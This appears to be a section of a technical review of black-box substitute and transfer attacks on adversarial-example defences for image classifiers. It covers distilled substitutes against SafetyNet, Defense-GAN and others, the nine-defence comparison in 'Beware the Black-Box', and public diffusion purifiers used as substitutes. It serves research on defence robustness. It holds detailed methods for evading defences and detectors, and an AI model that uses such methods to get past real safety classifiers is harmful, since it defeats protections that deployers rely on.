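Random feature nullification, introduced in *Adversary Resistant Deep Neural Networks with an Application to Malware Detection* (2016), sets randomly chosen pixels to zero before the image reaches the classifier, both in training and in use. Its inventors reported that it resisted 71.44% of adversarial examples when each pixel could change by 0.25. They hadn't published their code, so Hashemi and colleagues built their own version for MNIST, which zeroes half the pixels each time an image is submitted and has 96.63% accuracy. The substitute learned from 70,000 digits with added noise ranging from ±0.05 to ±0.35.

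Because the defence is random, an example counted as a success only if it fooled the target in more than 50 of 100 submissions. The table uses this criterion. Requiring more than 90 raised the mean l2 size of the perturbation from 2.13 to 2.96, still with 100% success. If every check used all 100 submissions, attacking a single digit could take up to 90,000 queries, in addition to those used for training.

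This is the only one of the four case studies in which they also ran the attack with a fixed limit of 0.25 per pixel. The attack fooled the target more than half the time on 94 of 100 digits and more than 90% of the time on 75. At the same limit, the 2016 loop reached those rates on 47 and 20 digits.

Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.33 becomes 1110000000. Like rounding, this encoding leaves no useful gradient. The target was a CIFAR-10 network that Athalye and colleagues had trained adversarially with this encoding. Hashemi and colleagues trained four substitutes on it, each with a different range of noise, from ±16/255 to ±40/255. Attacks using a single substitute succeeded on 96% to 99% of images with a mean change of about 3.5, while attacks using all four together succeeded on all 100 images with a mean change of 2.79.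 Hashemi and colleagues suggest that each substitute approximates the boundary better for some images than for others.

The 100% success rate is weak evidence about the defence's robustness at 8/255, the limit it was meant to withstand, because the attack could make changes of any size. The average successful change had an l2 norm 60% above 1.74, the maximum possible under that limit.

The older attacks probably also did worse here than they had to. At 8/255, the 2016 loop fooled the target only 1% of the time. Athalye and colleagues cite a test by the defence's inventors in which adversarial examples made on an ordinary adversarially trained network cut a thermometer-encoded network's accuracy to 67% at about the same limit. Hashemi and colleagues' target had 88.59% accuracy on clean images. If the two targets are comparable, a better choice of substitute would have improved the older attack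 by about 20 points without any distillation.

### A second substitute for SafetyNet's detector

SafetyNet's detector rounds the activations in a late layer of the classifier to a few levels and compares the resulting code with codes from known images. According to *SafetyNet* (2017), the comparison gives essentially no gradient unless the code is very close to a stored example, and the detector is very difficult to fool without access to it. The system also rejects an image if the second-highest class probability is more than a quarter of the highest.

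Here too, Hashemi and colleagues had to build their own version, on MNIST. They trained two substitutes on the classifier's logits, as before, and a separate network on the probability that the detector assigned to each noisy image. This substitute detector takes raw pixels, so the attacker doesn't need to know which layer supplies the real detector's input. Its output is a smooth function of the image that estimates whether the system will refuse it. The attacker can then use gradients from both kinds of substitute to push an image towards a wrong class and away from refusal at the same time.

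During crafting, each candidate was tested on the real system, where it had to receive a wrong label with sufficient confidence and be accepted by the detector. The attack succeeded on 98 of 100 digits. The 2016 loop never succeeded, even with changes of 0.5 per pixel, but it had no information about the detector during training. Much of the gap may therefore come from access to the detector's scores. A deployed system would more likely refuse the image without returning a score, which would give an attacker far less information.

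*Breaking the De-Pois Poisoning Defense* (2022) later used the same setup against a defence that screens for tampered training data, with one student network for the classifier and another for the screening network.

### Defense-GAN, with and without distillation

Defense-GAN contains a generator G, a network that turns a short random vector z into an image of a digit. Given an input x, the purifier looks for the z that makes G(z) most similar to x, using 200 steps of gradient descent from each of ten random starting points. The classifier receives only the best G(z). If that image differs too much from x, the system refuses the input.

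Hashemi and colleagues set the refusal threshold so high that the system accepted every clean test digit it classified correctly. This makes the detector lenient. When they ran the 2016 loop with changes of 0.5, 92 of 100 examples fooled the classifier, but the detector still caught all 92.

In the first of two attacks on the system, they distilled four substitutes from the purifier and classifier together, using seven noisy copies of the MNIST test set. Every query required running the purifier's search, so they tried only 15 digits. The attack succeeded on 12 of them (80%), with a mean change of 4.00.

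The second attack used one substitute, trained without distillation on the test digits and their ordinary labels. Each of the 20 training passes added fresh noise of up to ±0.95, and none queried Defense-GAN. The attack succeeded on all 100 digits with a mean change of 3.23, even though each example had to fool the system three times in a row.

With only 15 digits, the first attack's true success rate could plausibly be from about 52% to 96%. Chance would still rarely produce a gap this large. But the attacks differed in other ways. The second tried three wrong classes for each digit and kept the smallest successful change. It also used the target heavily while crafting images, first checking candidates against a faster version of Defense-GAN with one starting point and 30 steps. An outsider couldn't run that version, so "without querying the defence" is true only of the training.

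Hashemi and colleagues suggest that the generator removes much of the noise they add. Noisy copies of a digit that are far apart become nearly the same image before they reach the classifier, so the logits vary little and the substitute has little to learn from. They think making more queries might help but would be very slow.

If the purifier removed all the noise, the target would give every noisy copy of a digit the same logits as the clean digit. Those logits would nearly always favour the correct class, since the classifier gets 97.13% of clean digits right after purification. Distillation would then mean training on noisy digits with fixed and mostly correct answers, which is almost exactly the second attack, so querying the target would add very little.

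Srinivas and Fleuret also work out what noise does when the answers are fixed. The loss gains σ²‖∇z(x)‖², which penalises steep gradients in the substitute, instead of the term that compares two gradients. The second substitute was therefore learning to be smooth. Smoother substitutes tend to transfer better whatever the target, so its success doesn't show that it resembled Defense-GAN.

This casts some doubt on the other three results. Defense-GAN was the only defence for which Hashemi and colleagues trained a substitute on noise and ordinary labels. The ensemble baseline also didn't use the target's outputs, but its networks weren't trained on noise. A noise-trained network might have done well against random feature nullification too, since a classifier trained with half its pixels missing has also learned to tolerate corrupted images. It seems less likely to have worked against SafetyNet,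 because ordinary labels contain no information about which inputs a detector rejects. These experiments don't show how much the target's logits contributed.

*Towards more transferable adversarial attack in black-box manner* (2025) uses a similar substitute, a classifier built to guide a diffusion model and therefore to label images at many noise levels. The attack does not copy the target, but the paper reports that its adversarial examples transfer better to a range of networks and still work against diffusion-based defences.

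### What became of the four defences

Direct attacks have since defeated two of the four defences. Athalye and colleagues reduced an adversarially trained network with thermometer encoding to 30% accuracy at a perturbation of about 8/255, compared with roughly 50% for adversarial training alone, so the encoding had made the network easier to fool.

Defense-GAN took longer to defeat. Athalye and colleagues' attack left it with 55% accuracy. *The Robust Manifold Defense* (Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues, 2017, revised 2019) reduced this to 3% by searching among images that the generator can produce, which the purifier barely changes. It limited changes to 0.0051 per pixel, or a total l2 size of about 4.0. Hashemi and colleagues' noise-trained substitute produced changes of a similar size, with a mean of 3.23, and appears to have beaten Athalye and colleagues' direct attack of the same year, although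 some of its changes may have exceeded 4.0.

Random feature nullification did poorly in its original field, malware detection. In *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (2019), five of twelve attacks still evaded a detector with this defence at least 96% of the time. With the defence, the detector also missed 85.6% of unmodified malware, up from 11.7%.

SafetyNet seems to have attracted less attention. *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022) still describes it as relatively robust to attacks on the classifier and detector together, four years after the 98% result on a rebuilt version.

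### Diffusion purifiers

Diffusion models have since replaced the generator in purification defences. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) calls DiffPure the canonical diffusion-based defence for images. No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to distil a diffusion purifier and its classifier into one substitute.

The closest experiment is in *Keep It Real* by Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025). They trained a U-Net, a network that turns one image into another, to imitate only the purifier. Each attack step ran the image through the real purifier and classifier, but computed the gradient with the U-Net in place of the purifier. On 100 ImageNet images at 8/255, accuracy was 68% before the attack and 69% after it. At 64/255 it fell to 12%, compared with 27% for random noise. Räber and colleagues call these two results comparable and conclude that the gradients carried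 no usable signal, but the 15-point gap could reflect a weak one.

The same approach worked well on a purifier without randomness. Against a neural compression model called Hyperprior, PGD at 8/255 left accuracy practically unchanged at 78.72% when it used the model's own gradients, but reduced it to 0.02% when it used the U-Net's. Räber and colleagues had trained these U-Nets partly on noisy copies of the images, much as Hashemi and colleagues trained their substitutes. Räber and colleagues attribute the failure on the diffusion purifier to its large random variation, which the U-Net didn't capture.

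A substitute for the whole pipeline would only need to learn the average logits, which should be easier than learning the details of a random image. The problem Defense-GAN posed would remain if the purifier removes the noise that was supposed to be informative. The queries would also be slow. Räber and colleagues report that one diffusion defence takes over an hour to process 100 images on a single graphics card. At that speed, the 70,000 noisy digits used against random feature nullification would take 29 days, and 900 checks during crafting would take nine hours per image.

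Researchers who have the purifier's weights can now attack it without a substitute. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) attacks screenshots of web pages shown to AI agents. It computes exact gradients through every denoising step, recomputing intermediate results to save memory. With a perturbation limit of 128/255, two purifiers still kept 30% and 35% accuracy on ten pages. A change that large can turn any page almost uniformly grey, so the direct attack probably missed adversarial examples that a different source of gradients might find.

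## Nine defended systems compared with an undefended classifier

Hashemi and colleagues tested each of their four defences differently, so it's hard to tell from their results how much protection a defence adds to the classifier inside it. In *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), Mahmood and colleagues measured this directly by running the same substitute attack on nine defences and an undefended classifier. They used the same network inside the pipelines wherever the defence allowed it.

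The table lists the targets and their accuracy on unmodified test images (clean accuracy). The number after BaRT (Barrage of Random Transforms) is how many transformations it applies, and the number after BUZz (Buffer Zones) is how many classifiers must agree.

| Target | What the defence does | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | nothing | 92.8% | 93.6% |
| Ensemble Diversity | averages three networks trained to disagree about the less likely classes | 94.3% | 94.9% |
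| Error-correcting codes | gives each class a 32-bit codeword, which four networks predict between them | 89.1% | 92.1% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | keeps only the largest values in each layer, which masks gradients | 87.5% | 93.0% |
| Distribution Classifier | resizes and pads the image at random many times, then classifies the spread of scores | 83.2% | 92.6% |
| ComDefend | compresses and rebuilds the image with two networks | 88.5% | 93.0% |
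| Feature Distillation | applies a modified JPEG compression | 71.3% | 85.3% |
| The Odds are Odd | refuses images whose noisy copies have suspicious logits | 71.4% | 75.5% |
| BaRT-1 | applies one random transformation | 85.7% | 90.4% |
| BaRT-10 (BaRT-8 on Fashion-MNIST) | applies the most transformations tested | 48.7% | 71.4% |
| BUZz-2 | refuses unless two classifiers agree | 85.1% | 85.4% |
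| BUZz-8 | refuses unless eight classifiers agree | 75.7% | 77.8% |

BaRT and Feature Distillation were designed for the much larger images of ImageNet. Mahmood and colleagues had to adapt them to images of 32×32 and 28×28 pixels, which may explain some of the lost accuracy.

### The attack

The attacker's substitute is a small network with four convolutional layers and two fully connected ones. Mahmood and colleagues trained it in two ways.

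In the "pure" attack, the substitute learns from the target's training images with their original labels. The attacker never queries the target, so every target receives the same adversarial examples. In the "adaptive" attack, the attacker submits the training images to the target and trains the substitute on the hard labels it returns instead of the original ones. The attacker then enlarges the set with the 2016 loop, using a step of 0.1. Over four rounds of training, the set grows from 50,000 images to 400,000 on CIFAR-10 and from 60,000 to 480,000 on Fashion-MNIST, and the target labels all of them.

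The comparison also includes weaker versions of the adaptive attack, in which the attacker starts with 75%, 50%, 25% or 1% of the training images. With 1% of CIFAR-10, the attacker has 500 original images and makes about 4,000 queries.

Once the substitute is ready, the attacker uses it to craft examples with six methods: FGSM, the basic iterative method, the momentum method, PGD, the Carlini-Wagner attack and the elastic-net attack. The elastic-net attack is similar to Carlini-Wagner but also penalises the sum of the absolute changes. Each method has a targeted and an untargeted version, making twelve attacks. The journal version by Mahmood and colleagues gives the l-infinity limits as 0.05 on CIFAR-10 (about 13 brightness levels) and 0.1 on Fashion-MNIST (about 25).

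Some of the twelve attacks are weak tests of the defences. After the adaptive attack with all the training data, the undefended CIFAR-10 classifier still correctly classified 98.6% of the untargeted Carlini-Wagner examples and 98.7% of the elastic-net ones, which leaves a defence little room to improve. These examples probably stop just past the substitute's boundary and so rarely cross the target's. The untargeted momentum attack gives the most informative results because it was the most effective on both datasets, reducing the undefended classifier's accuracy to 25.9% on CIFAR-10 and 11.1% on Fashion-MNIST.

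### Gains over no defence

Mahmood and colleagues score each defence by

A = D − V,

where D is the defence accuracy of the defended system and V is that of the undefended classifier under the same kind of attack. Under the untargeted momentum attack on CIFAR-10, for example, BUZz-8 handled 92.6% of adversarial examples correctly and the undefended classifier 25.9%, so A is 66.7 percentage points. A negative A means that the defended system did worse than the classifier with no defence.

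On each dataset, seven of the nine defences gained less than 25 points against each of the twelve attacks, even in their best configuration. The exceptions on CIFAR-10 were BUZz and Odds, which gained 31.9 points under the momentum attack. The best BaRT version gained 18.4, Feature Distillation 13.8 and ComDefend 8.4. The other four did worse than the undefended classifier: Distribution Classifier by 1.0 point, error-correcting codes by 3.0, Ensemble Diversity by 11.2 and k-Winners-Take-All by 12.4.

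On Fashion-MNIST, the exceptions were BUZz and BaRT. BUZz-8 gained 80.9 points over the undefended classifier, which scored 11.1%. BaRT-6 gained 30.6 points but still failed on 58% of the adversarial examples. Odds gained only 2.4 points.

The defences with large gains also lost a lot of clean accuracy. BUZz-8 lost about 17 points on CIFAR-10 and 16 on Fashion-MNIST, and BaRT-6 lost 15 on Fashion-MNIST. The smaller BUZz-2 arguably has the better trade-off, since on CIFAR-10 it gained 49.3 points and lost 7.7 points of clean accuracy.

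*Beware the Black-Box* has four authors, three of whom had invented BUZz the year before, specifically to resist this kind of attacker. They had also developed the attack set-up for that earlier work. This doesn't invalidate BUZz's success, but it was the only one of the nine defences whose designers had already tested it against an attacker with the training data and queries.

### How much data the attacker needs

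The next table shows defence accuracy under the untargeted momentum attack on CIFAR-10 as the attacker's share of the training data grows:

| Training data | Undefended | k-Winners-Take-All | Odds | BaRT-10 | BUZz-8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 79.3% | 77.5% | 89.7% | 46.8% | 99.3% |
| 25% | 59.7% | 33.9% | 75.8% | 38.9% | 97.1% |
| 50% | 42.6% | 18.5% | 61.1% | 41.8% | 94.7% |
| 75% | 39.2% | 14.9% | 58.8% | 39.1% | 94.2% |
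| 100% | 25.9% | 13.5% | 57.8% | 38.2% | 92.6% |

Most targets get steadily weaker as the attacker's data increases. BaRT-10 barely changes after the first row, and even in that row most of its errors have little to do with the attack, since it misclassifies about half of ordinary images.

BaRT-10 also shows how misleading A can be. As the attacker's share of the data grows from 1% to 100%, BaRT-10's accuracy falls by about 9 points, but its A rises from −32.5 to +12.3 because the undefended classifier's accuracy falls by 53 points.

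On Fashion-MNIST, a quarter of the data was nearly as good as all of it. The undefended classifier kept 47.5% accuracy against an attacker with 1% of the images, 13.5% with 25% and 11.1% with all of them. (The published row for k-Winners-Take-All at 25% gives it a clean accuracy of 8.4%, against 93.0% everywhere else, so that row is probably a mistake.)

These results don't separate the effect of having more data from the effect of making more queries. Every attacker runs four rounds, so one who starts with 1% of the images also makes 1% of the queries. An attacker with 500 images could run more rounds or submit public photographs, and might do considerably better than the result in the first row.

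### What the target's labels add

Mahmood and colleagues report that the pure and adaptive attacks "follow similar trends", meaning that mostly the same defences come out ahead. That is true of A, but A can't show how much distillation helps the attacker, because V changes along with D. It is more useful to compare each target's defence accuracy under the two attacks. These are the figures for the untargeted momentum attack when the attacker has all the training data:

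| Target | CIFAR-10, original labels | CIFAR-10, target's labels | Fashion-MNIST, original labels | Fashion-MNIST, target's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 38.4% | 25.9% | 35.1% | 11.1% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 38.5% | 13.5% | 36.3% | 6.3% |
| Ensemble Diversity | 38.5% | 14.7% | 32.1% | 10.4% |
| Error-correcting codes | 38.1% | 22.9% | 43.6% | 18.5% |
| Distribution Classifier | 40.0% | 24.9% | 37.7% | 10.0% |
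| ComDefend | 36.4% | 34.3% | 41.1% | 18.5% |
| Feature Distillation | 39.4% | 39.7% | 36.2% | 6.8% |
| Odds | 61.7% | 57.8% | 36.6% | 13.5% |
| BaRT-1 | 47.3% | 39.8% | 48.8% | 33.9% |
| BaRT-10 (BaRT-8) | 36.5% | 38.2% | 45.9% | 36.5% |
| BUZz-2 | 69.9% | 75.2% | 79.8% | 73.1% |
| BUZz-8 | 89.2% | 92.6% | 90.3% | 92.0% |

On Fashion-MNIST, distillation lowers the accuracy of seven of the nine defences by more than 20 points, and only BUZz-8 resists it completely. The journal version by Mahmood and colleagues presents this comparison as evidence that the attack adapts to its target, but makes it only for Fashion-MNIST. The effect is much less consistent on CIFAR-10, where four defences lose 15 to 25 points and the others lose little or nothing. With 1,000 images per test, a difference of less than about 4 points could easily be chance.

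Some of the apparent failures on CIFAR-10 come from the choice of test images. The Carlini-Wagner examples hardly affect the targets, so accuracy on them is roughly each target's accuracy without an attack. With the original labels, Feature Distillation scored 67.5% on these examples, close to its clean accuracy of 71.3%. With the target's labels it scored 96.6%, which would be very unlikely unless the test used only images that it had already classified correctly. The pure attack's results therefore seem to count the pipeline's ordinary mistakes as successful attacks, while the adaptive attack's results don't.

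A rough correction is to divide each momentum figure by the Carlini-Wagner figure from the same test. For Feature Distillation, this gives 39.4/67.5, or 58%, with the original labels and 39.7/96.6, or 41%, with the target's labels. The defense therefore loses 17 points when the substitute is distilled, whereas the uncorrected figures show no loss. The corrected losses on CIFAR-10 are 31 points for k-Winners-Take-All, 26 for Ensemble Diversity, 23 for Distribution Classifier, 19 for error-correcting codes and 15 for the undefended classifier. Odds loses 7, ComDefend 6, and the BaRT versions between 3 and 13. Both BUZz versions still do about 3 points better against the distilled substitute.

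On CIFAR-10, distillation helped most against defences that modify the networks and leave the image mostly unchanged, and least against those that reject images or transform them heavily. This fits the earlier argument that ordinary images reveal little about which changes a preprocessing stage will remove. But the pattern isn't general, because on Fashion-MNIST distillation helped as much against ComDefend and Odds as against the undefended classifier.

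k-Winners-Take-All and Ensemble Diversity seem to have made copying more effective. Under the pure attack, which gives every target the same examples, both did about as well on CIFAR-10 as no defence. They did much worse than no defence only when the attacker distilled them, and this also happened with 25%, 50% and 75% of the data. Mahmood and colleagues attribute k-Winners-Take-All's result to its slightly lower clean accuracy, which they trace to a difference between software libraries. That doesn't explain why the same network did about as well as the undefended classifier under the pure attack. They say they have no adequate explanation for Ensemble Diversity, whose clean accuracy is higher than the undefended classifier's. Perhaps a small network can learn these systems' answers on the loop's synthetic images more easily, but the experiment doesn't test this.

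The comparison also doesn't fully isolate the effect of the labels. The adaptive attacker trains on eight times as many images, most of them synthetic. An undefended network usually classifies nearly all its own training images correctly, so relabelling them changes almost nothing. The undefended network's drop from 35.1% to 11.1% on Fashion-MNIST must therefore come mostly from the synthetic images and the labels it gave them. Giving each synthetic image the label of its original photograph instead of the target's label would show how much the target's labels matter. Mahmood and colleagues don't report such a test.

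### Refusals

Odds and BUZz both contain detectors. Mahmood and colleagues suggest that the detectors weaken the attack by leaving the attacker with fewer training labels, since their attacker discards every image that the target refuses. They didn't give the substitute a "refused" class because they would then have had to change the untargeted attacks, which might otherwise produce images that the target refuses. They leave open whether such a substitute would do better. BUZz's results are therefore for an attacker who ignores its main defence, although Hashemi and colleagues had already modelled a detector with a separate substitute in 2018.

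Most of the protection must come when the attacker submits the finished examples, not from a shortage of labels. In the pure attack, the attacker uses the original labels and loses none to refusals, yet on CIFAR-10 BUZz-8 still handled 89.2% of the examples and Odds 61.7%. To beat BUZz-8, an example has to make all eight classifiers choose the same wrong class.

The shortage may still explain, as the journal version suggests, why distillation adds nothing against BUZz-8. After three steps of the loop, a synthetic image can differ from the original photograph by about 76 brightness levels per value, and BUZz-8 probably refuses many such images. But Odds also refuses many clean Fashion-MNIST images, yet distillation reduced its accuracy on that dataset from 36.6% to 13.5%.

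The scoring also counts a refusal as a mistake if the image is clean and as a success if it is adversarial, even when the two images are almost identical. A system that refused every image would therefore have a defence accuracy of 100%. BUZz-8's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 75.7%, but its defence accuracy is 99.8% under the pure Carlini-Wagner attack, which barely affects any of the targets. The gap suggests that BUZz-8 refuses about 24% of clean test images.

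Mahmood, Nguyen and colleagues (2019), in *Buffer Zone based Defense against Adversarial Examples in Image Classification*, the paper that introduced BUZz, proposed a measure that charges for lost clean accuracy:

δ = γ + (p − γ)α.

Here p is the undefended classifier's clean accuracy, γ is how much the defence reduces clean accuracy, and α is the attack's success rate on images that the defended system classifies correctly before the attack. δ is the total drop in accuracy from an undefended classifier with no attacker to a defended one under attack, so lower is better.

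For BUZz-8 under the adaptive momentum attack on CIFAR-10, p is 0.928, γ is 0.171 and α is 0.074, which gives a δ of about 0.23. δ is 0.52 for Odds and 0.69 for the undefended classifier. BUZz-8 still has by far the lowest δ of the three, but the gap between Odds and no defence shrinks from 32 points to 17. A system that refused every image would now get the worst possible score, because it would have no clean accuracy. However, δ still counts refusing an adversarial image as a full success, which may not suit someone who needs an answer for every image.

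### Substitute attacks and direct queries

Mahmood and colleagues left out attacks that query the target directly, because even slight randomness can defeat them. This is reasonable for BaRT, which is random, but k-Winners-Take-All, Feature Distillation and BUZz aren't. The paper that introduced BUZz gave another reason: hard-label attacks need many queries and perform worse than substitutes trained on the original labels.

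That second reason didn't hold up for long. Mahmood and Rathbun (2021), in *Back in Black*, surveyed 20 black-box attacks and collected their published results. The table shows three of the untargeted results for CIFAR-10, all from attacks that use only hard labels and keep to an l-infinity limit:

| Attack | Limit | Queries | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled substitute, momentum method | 0.05 | up to 400,000 in total | 74.1% |
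| HopSkipJump, hard labels | 0.031 | 1,022 per image | 99.7% |
| RayS, hard labels | 0.031 | 793 per image | 99.8% |

The 74.1% is 100% minus the V of 25.9% for the undefended classifier in *Beware the Black-Box*. The survey gives no query count for the substitute attack, and the 400,000 follows from the size of the training set. The direct attacks succeeded far more often, with smaller changes and without any training data. Their one disadvantage is that the number of queries grows with every image. At 793 queries per image, RayS exceeds the substitute's 400,000 after about 505 images, while the substitute needs only one submission for each new image.

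The three attacks were run on different networks, and Mahmood and Rathbun warn against comparing success rates too directly. They classify each result by whether success requires each of three things: producing a wrong label, staying within a query budget, and keeping the change within a size limit. On an ImageNet network, their survey lists 100% success for ZO-ADMM and 92.2% for Square, but only Square had to respect a size limit. RayS and the substitute attack fall into the same category under this scheme, but it doesn't account for the size of the limit or the amount of training data the attacker holds, both of which favoured the substitute here.

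A better substitute could narrow the gap. Jindal and colleagues used a ResNet with the same architecture as its target and reached 97.64% with a smaller limit and far fewer queries. Mahmood and colleagues used a small plain network against a 56-layer ResNet, so their 74.1% is probably lower than distillation can achieve. The defence accuracies in their tables may be too high for the same reason.

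The three results in the table don't show which method works better on a defended pipeline. They are all for undefended classifiers, and Sitawarin and colleagues found that even resizing the image can make HopSkipJump much less effective. Neither paper tests RayS and a distilled substitute against the same nine defences with the same limits and number of queries, which would be a direct comparison.

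### White-box attacks and later defences

Researchers had already defeated several of the nine defences by other means. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), published a few months before *Beware the Black-Box*, attacked defences using their weights and an objective designed for each one. It found that Ensemble Diversity wasn't robust, then tested error-correcting codes to see whether another ensemble would do better. According to Mahmood and colleagues, its attacks also greatly weakened error-correcting codes and exposed weaknesses in k-Winners-Take-All and Odds.

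For the two ensembles and k-Winners-Take-All, the substitute attack leads to the same conclusion as attacks that use the defence's weights, but for Odds it doesn't. Odds was the second-best defence against the substitute on CIFAR-10, although an attacker with its weights could get around its statistical test. The failure of a substitute attack is therefore weak evidence that a defence is robust.

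The comparison also leaves out adversarial training. Mahmood and colleagues excluded it because it can be added to almost any defence and would have obscured what each one contributes. *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes* (2023) describes defences based on adversarial training as the best, and combines it with the error-correcting ensembles that had failed on their own. Purifiers have also moved to diffusion models. The 2020 figures are therefore weak evidence of how well a distilled substitute would do against the strongest pipelines now in use.

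## Attacking from a public model instead of a distilled copy

Distilling a pipeline usually takes thousands of queries. An attacker can avoid them by crafting adversarial examples on a public model, or on a published defence of the same kind as the target's. The queries are worth making only if examples crafted on the distilled copy fool the target noticeably more often than examples crafted on the best public substitute.

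### What a public model shares with the target

Public models have often been trained on the same images as the target. In *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) measured how much this helps an attacker. They collected about two million photographs from the web, used some of them to train substitutes with up to 25 classes, and attacked ordinary ImageNet networks. Perturbations made on four of these substitutes lowered the targets' accuracy by 58.11%, compared with 71.93% for perturbations made on public ImageNet networks of the same four architectures. For two other groups of substitutes, the public networks' advantage was about 4 and 10 points. Some of this advantage may come from the classes, since the public networks also shared all 1,000 classes with the targets.

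The same researchers then let the attacker query the target. They pushed images towards another class until the target's label changed, and trained simple two-class substitutes on images from both sides of the change. With 10,000 images per class, the attack improved by 5.1% over the version without queries. This is a modest gain, although the substitutes were very simple. In Mahmood and colleagues' comparison, the distilled substitute beat the one trained on original labels by 12.5 points on the undefended CIFAR-10 classifier, after up to 400,000 queries.

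### One public purifier against eight others

All of those targets were undefended. The July 2026 paper *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* tests whether a public purifier can substitute for a private one. Its attack, PGDTransfer, runs ordinary PGD through a purifier and a classifier together. The purifier uses DDIM, which runs a diffusion model in a few large denoising steps instead of many small ones.

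The perturbation limit is 4/255. At each of 40 steps, the attacker passes the current image through the purifier five times with fresh noise, averages the classifier's loss over the five results, and computes the gradient back through the three denoising steps to the pixels. One image takes about 2.3 minutes. The attacker then sends the finished image to pipelines it has never queried, which use other purifiers.

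The table gives the transfer success rates for three substitutes. All three contain the same ordinary ResNet-50 classifier, and differ only in what comes before it:

| Target's purifier | Substitute with no purifier | Substitute with a mean filter | Substitute with DDIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% (direct attack) | 51.4% | 87.6% |
| Mean filter | 31.4% | 100% (direct attack) | 94.2% |
| Gaussian noise and blur | 32.8% | 100% | 96.2% |
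| JPEG, quality 20 | 19.4% | 35.8% | 82.2% |
| DiffPure | 6.0% | 7.4% | 63.6% |
| MimicDiffusion | 24.8% | 44.4% | 80.8% |
| ContrastDiff | 5.0% | 8.8% | 58.0% |
| DCDefense | 6.0% | 9.8% | 69.6% |
| SSNI | 6.2% | 13.2% | 91.2% |

The paper's headline average for DDIM, 80.4%, includes the target with no purifier. The average is 79.5% over the eight purifiers and 72.6% over the five that use diffusion (the last five rows).

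Transfer from weak purifiers to strong ones is poor. Examples made through the mean filter, which replaces each pixel with the average of its neighbourhood, work on the diffusion purifiers only 16.7% of the time on average, and those made through the Gaussian purifier work 19.4% of the time. In the other direction, examples made through DDIM work on both of these filters more than 94% of the time. The paper explains this by measuring which pixels of a purified image still respond to small random changes in the input. Strong purifiers leave fewer such pixels, so a perturbation made through a weak purifier may rely on pixels that a stronger one smooths over.

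DDIM also closely resembles some of its targets, since it runs with the same noise setting as four of the five diffusion purifiers. A matching setting can't be essential, because the attack still succeeded 80.8% of the time against MimicDiffusion, which uses a very different one.

Attacks built on the public purifier, DDIM, also worked much better than those built on the U-Net that Räber and colleagues trained to imitate a purifier. At 8/255, where the U-Net attacks had failed, the DDIM attacks fooled every diffusion purifier in the table at least 97% of the time. The two experiments used different defences and images, but a likely reason for the gap is that DDIM, unlike the U-Net, is random, and the attack averages over that randomness.

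### Stricter tests of transfer

A large perturbation may damage an image enough to confuse almost any classifier, even one that shares no particular weakness with the substitute. The July 2026 paper therefore uses untargeted attacks at 4/255 as its main test, instead of the usual 16/255, and adds targeted attacks as a further check.

These changes greatly reduce transfer between ordinary classifiers. The best of seven attacks, crafted on a ResNet-50, fooled three other ordinary networks 71.9% of the time on average in the usual test at 16/255. The rate fell to 14.3% at 4/255, to 11.7% for a chosen class at 16/255, and to 0.3% for a chosen class at 4/255. The purifier attack holds up much better. At 16/255 it produced the chosen class 82.3% of the time, an average that again includes the target with no purifier.

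According to the paper, every system classified all the test images correctly before the attack, but it also reports clean accuracies of 87.0% to 97.8% for the purified pipelines and 100% for the bare classifier. If those figures come from the same 500 images, an average of about 7 percentage points of the success rate on purified pipelines comes from mistakes the pipelines make without any attack. That wouldn't change the overall result, because the same mistakes also count toward the success rate of the attack without a purifier, which averages only 16.5% on these pipelines.

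### The classifier was the same

The key condition in this experiment is that the attacker had the target's exact classifier. The paper fixes the classifier to isolate the effect of the purifier, and argues that sharing it doesn't make transfer inevitable. The mean filter's poor results support this, since they show that having the same classifier isn't enough without a suitable purifier. However, they don't show whether an attacker with a suitable purifier could succeed using a different classifier.

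The paper's other results suggest that it often wouldn't be. Ordinary PGD examples made on the ResNet-50 at 4/255 fooled the three other classifiers only 2.8% of the time on average, with no purifier involved. Optimising through a purifier may also produce perturbations that transfer better between classifiers, but the experiment doesn't test that. The 80.4% therefore applies when an operator puts a private purifier in front of a public classifier. This is realistic, since people often reuse published networks, but it gives the attacker access to the classifier itself as well as the pipeline's answers.

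If the classifier is also private, an attacker could combine the two methods by putting a public purifier in front of a new network and training only that network on the pipeline's labels. The substitute would then be about as insensitive to small changes as the pipeline from the start, and the attacker would use the queries to copy the classifier. None of the experiments described here tests this combination.

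### Adversarially trained targets

Instead of a purifier, a target may use a classifier hardened by adversarial training. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) compared two ResNet-50 targets on ImageNet, one ordinary and one adversarially trained. Perturbations were limited to 4/255, and most of the attacks used the same ordinary substitute, a wider network of the same family. Changing only the target's training almost eliminated transfer. The momentum method fooled the ordinary target 57.77% of the time and the hardened one 1.53%. The success rate of LGV, which crafts examples on many versions of one substitute collected during extra training, fell from 90.11% to 1.33% (other tables in the paper give 2.92% instead of 1.33%).

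At 16/255, running the momentum method for five times as many steps raised its success rate against the hardened target only from 10.52% to 12.67%.

Part of the explanation is that the hardened target is harder to fool. AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks that here uses the target's own weights, succeeded on 43.84% of images at 4/255. Square, which repeatedly queries the target for its scores, reached 16.05%. Unless the defence masks its gradients, attacks through a substitute shouldn't be expected to beat a strong direct attack, so even an excellent copy of this target would probably have a transfer success rate below 44%. A low rate may therefore be due more to the target's robustness than to poor copying, so it is worth comparing with the direct rate whenever the researcher has the weights.

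An ordinary substitute also produces the wrong kind of perturbation, and distillation doesn't automatically fix this. A hardened classifier and an ordinary one mostly give the same labels on clean photographs, so a network trained on those labels may end up close to an ordinary public model. To avoid this, the attacker can submit perturbed images for labelling or train the substitute adversarially too. Papernot and colleagues' loop submits altered images, but its perturbations of size 0.3 still almost never fooled the more strongly hardened of their MNIST classifiers.

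### How robust the substitute should be

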